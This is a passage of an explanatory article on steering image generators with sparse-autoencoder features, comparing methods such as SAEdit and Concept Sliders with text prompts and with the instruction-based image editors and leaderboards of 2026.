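Editing photographs is also difficult, because an edit inside a denoiser changes a picture while the generator is drawing it. The user first has to find noise from which the generator will redraw the photograph, a step called inversion. Kamenetsky and colleagues combined SAEdit with an existing inversion method and made people in photographs laugh, cry or look older, but they show only examples.

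Prompts have weaknesses too, most clearly in keeping unwanted content out of an image. In the nudity tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a negative prompt let through about six times as many adversarial images as Kim and Ghadiyaram's feature subtraction. Prompts can also apply a property to the wrong object, an error that a masked feature edit avoids.

### When the prompt and the feature disagree

Feature steering rarely replaces the prompt entirely, so if the prompt is for a dog and the edit adds a cat, the later blocks receive both.

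Because of such conflicts, Goodfire restricted the prompt to style in Paint With Ember and used the canvas to set the objects and their positions. This suits the SAE, which covers only the composition block. Goodfire expects that SAEs on later layers could control style as well, in which case the tool might not need a prompt.

A feature can also need a related prompt to work. The FLUX.1 anime feature, for example, changed the image for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". It is hard to tell in advance which features will need such a prompt.

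An edit can succeed even when it conflicts with the text prompt. On SANA-Sprint and SANA, contrastive search had its largest advantage over plain search in the D-Scope cases where the original prompt includes a competing property. For example, if the prompt includes green and the requested edit is red, contrastive search favours features whose patches are red and definitely not green. These features may counteract part of the prompt's effect, though Xu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

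### Sliders that need no autoencoder

Gradual control is not unique to SAEs. Concept Sliders, one of the best-known alternatives, trains a small addition to the generator's weights for each concept. Where the generator has a weight matrix $W$, the slider uses

$$W'=W+\alpha BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, so they have far fewer numbers to train than $W$ contains. If $W$ has 1,280 rows and columns and the product has rank 4, $B$ and $A$ together have 10,240 trained numbers, compared with 1.6 million in $W$. The user moves the slider by changing $\alpha$.

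For an input $x$, the slider changes the layer's output by $\alpha BAx$. This change depends on $x$, so an age slider can add a different vector for a child's face than for an adult's. Additive steering with a feature adds the same vector to both, so any adaptation to the face must happen in later layers. Users can also train a slider on sample images instead of prompts, so they can use one for a property they can't describe.

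Sliders need a separate training run for every new concept, whereas one SAE supplies thousands of features. Kamenetsky and colleagues trained sliders on FLUX to compare the two approaches on the same generator. Their user study covered 20 edits, each shown at three strengths. The table gives the share of responses that favoured SAEdit.

| Compared with | Keeps the person's identity | Clearer and more gradual | Better overall |
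|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 71% | 67% | 71% |
| FluxSpace | 59% | 92% | 93% |
| Flux Kontext, varying guidance | 73% | 71% | 70% |
| Flux Kontext, varying the wording | 60% | 68% | 70% |

If the 390 responses were split evenly among the four competing methods, each percentage is based on about 98 answers and could be off by about nine points. Users' overall preference for SAEdit is therefore clear in every row. It is much less certain that SAEdit keeps the person's identity better than the reworded instructions do, because 60% is barely distinguishable from an even split. The middle column favors methods that make gradual edits, which Flux Kontext was not built to do.

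Kamenetsky and colleagues also ran a larger automatic test with 432 edits, in which they plotted how well each edit matched its description against its LPIPS score. SAEdit outperformed these methods there too. However, both tests contain only pictures of people, and Ekin and Gandelsman found that SAEdit barely worked on styles.

Edits made of separate features have an advantage over trained sliders and dense vectors because a user can recognize and remove individual features. For some complex edits, Kamenetsky and colleagues got cleaner results by adding or removing a few features by hand, though they give no figures for this.

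### The result from language models

The best-known evidence against steering with SAEs comes from language models. *AxBench* (2025) tested ways of making a chatbot write about a given concept. The SAE methods it evaluated did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt, and worse than simple steering methods that need no SAE.

D-Scope's results have a similar order. The rewritten prompt and the dense direction both gain more than the best single feature on all three generators. The case for features is still better for images than for text, because an image edit usually has to leave most of the picture unchanged. A rewritten prompt does this badly, while a feature edit can use a mask to protect the surroundings, which has no equivalent in a chatbot's answer.

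In the main reply to *AxBench*, Arad and colleagues raised SAE steering scores by discarding features with little effect on the output, which shows that SAEs had been underrated as a steering method. The filter doesn't change how well prompting works, so it is a better reply to the comparison with other steering methods than to the comparison with prompts. D-Scope chooses features by what activates them, so a similar filter may improve its steering too.

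Another approach, SAE-TS, uses an SAE to specify and measure the edit but does not add the SAE's decoder directions. Instead, this 2024 method, which Xu and colleagues cite, constructs a steering vector that activates a chosen feature with few side effects.

### Instruction-based editors in late 2026

Most people who want to change a picture now give it to an editing model and type what they want changed. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's image models produce 4 billion images a week, and that the new version edits more precisely and keeps characters and products consistent across edits. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported improvements in following instructions over several rounds and in preserving the subjects of reference photos.

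Arena (2026), a site that ranks models by people's votes, had collected 32 million votes on 64 image editors by November 16. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst led with a rating of 1,519, ahead of GPT-Image-2.5 Flare at 1,484. The same two models lead Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*, which uses blind votes from a recruited panel and the public, with ratings of 1,181 and 1,162. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 is third there with 1,135. The two sites' ratings are not comparable.

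These are Elo ratings, in which a lead of $d$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

The leader on Artificial Analysis should therefore beat the runner-up in only about 53% of comparisons, and Step1X-Edit, an editor from April 2025 with a rating of 674, in about 95%. Editors have improved so much that SAEdit's win over Flux Kontext in 2025 is weak evidence of how SAEdit would do against the current leaders.

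Some image editors now compete on keeping the rest of the picture unchanged, which rewritten prompts did poorly in D-Scope's tests. Ideogram released version 4.6 of its model on November 19, 2026, and advertises edits that leave everything else untouched. It reports a score of 1,892 on a test of several edits in a row by the evaluation company Rapidata, compared with 1,866 for its previous version, 1,805 for ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 and 1,697 for FLUX 3 Image. The margins of error of the two Ideogram versions overlap. Neither this score nor the two leaderboards' ratings show how much changed outside the edited region, so they can't be compared with D-Scope's figures.

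The editors also accept images and masks. Ideogram lets users mask the area to edit and supply up to five reference images, which can show a texture or a kind of light that the user can't describe. OpenAI's Images 2.5 works from sketches as well as photos. These options weaken the case for using features to control where an edit applies or to change properties that have no name.

Instructions still leave many details to the model. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the developer Willison (2026) gave the Sunburst model a line chart and asked for a raccoon scientist studying it thoughtfully. The picture showed the raccoon in front of a labelled chart, but the model also added a desk, a mug with OpenAI's logo and a stack of three books, none of which the instruction mentioned. The user can ask the model to remove the mug, but each request produces another picture to check.

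Feature steering offers finer control than text prompts over how much an image changes. A user can generate the same face at ten values of a "smile" feature and choose between the sixth and the seventh, while text prompts require a different phrase for each. Painting with features is also fast. Goodfire chose SDXL Turbo because it generates images in nearly real time, so the image can update as the user paints. OpenAI gives six seconds as the shortest generation time for its faster model at low quality.

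Feature steering loses much of this advantage because outsiders can set features only in models with public weights, which are weaker than the best closed ones. The best open editor on Arena, Qwen-Image-2.1, has a rating of roughly 1,367 points, 90% of the leader's. If Arena's ratings follow the same formula, people would prefer the leader about 70% of the time. The generators in the steering studies are weaker still. SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt have 0.6 billion parameters each, and SDXL Turbo dates from 2023. A company with a closed editor could train SAEs on it and offer the features as sliders beside the text box, which would give users gradual control without the loss of picture quality.

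Instruction-based editors can't replace feature steering for studying how a generator works. An editor can turn a dress red on request, but the result doesn't indicate which activations carried the colour. Setting a single feature and observing how the dress changes can indicate this, provided that the experimenter also tries random directions of the same length for comparison.
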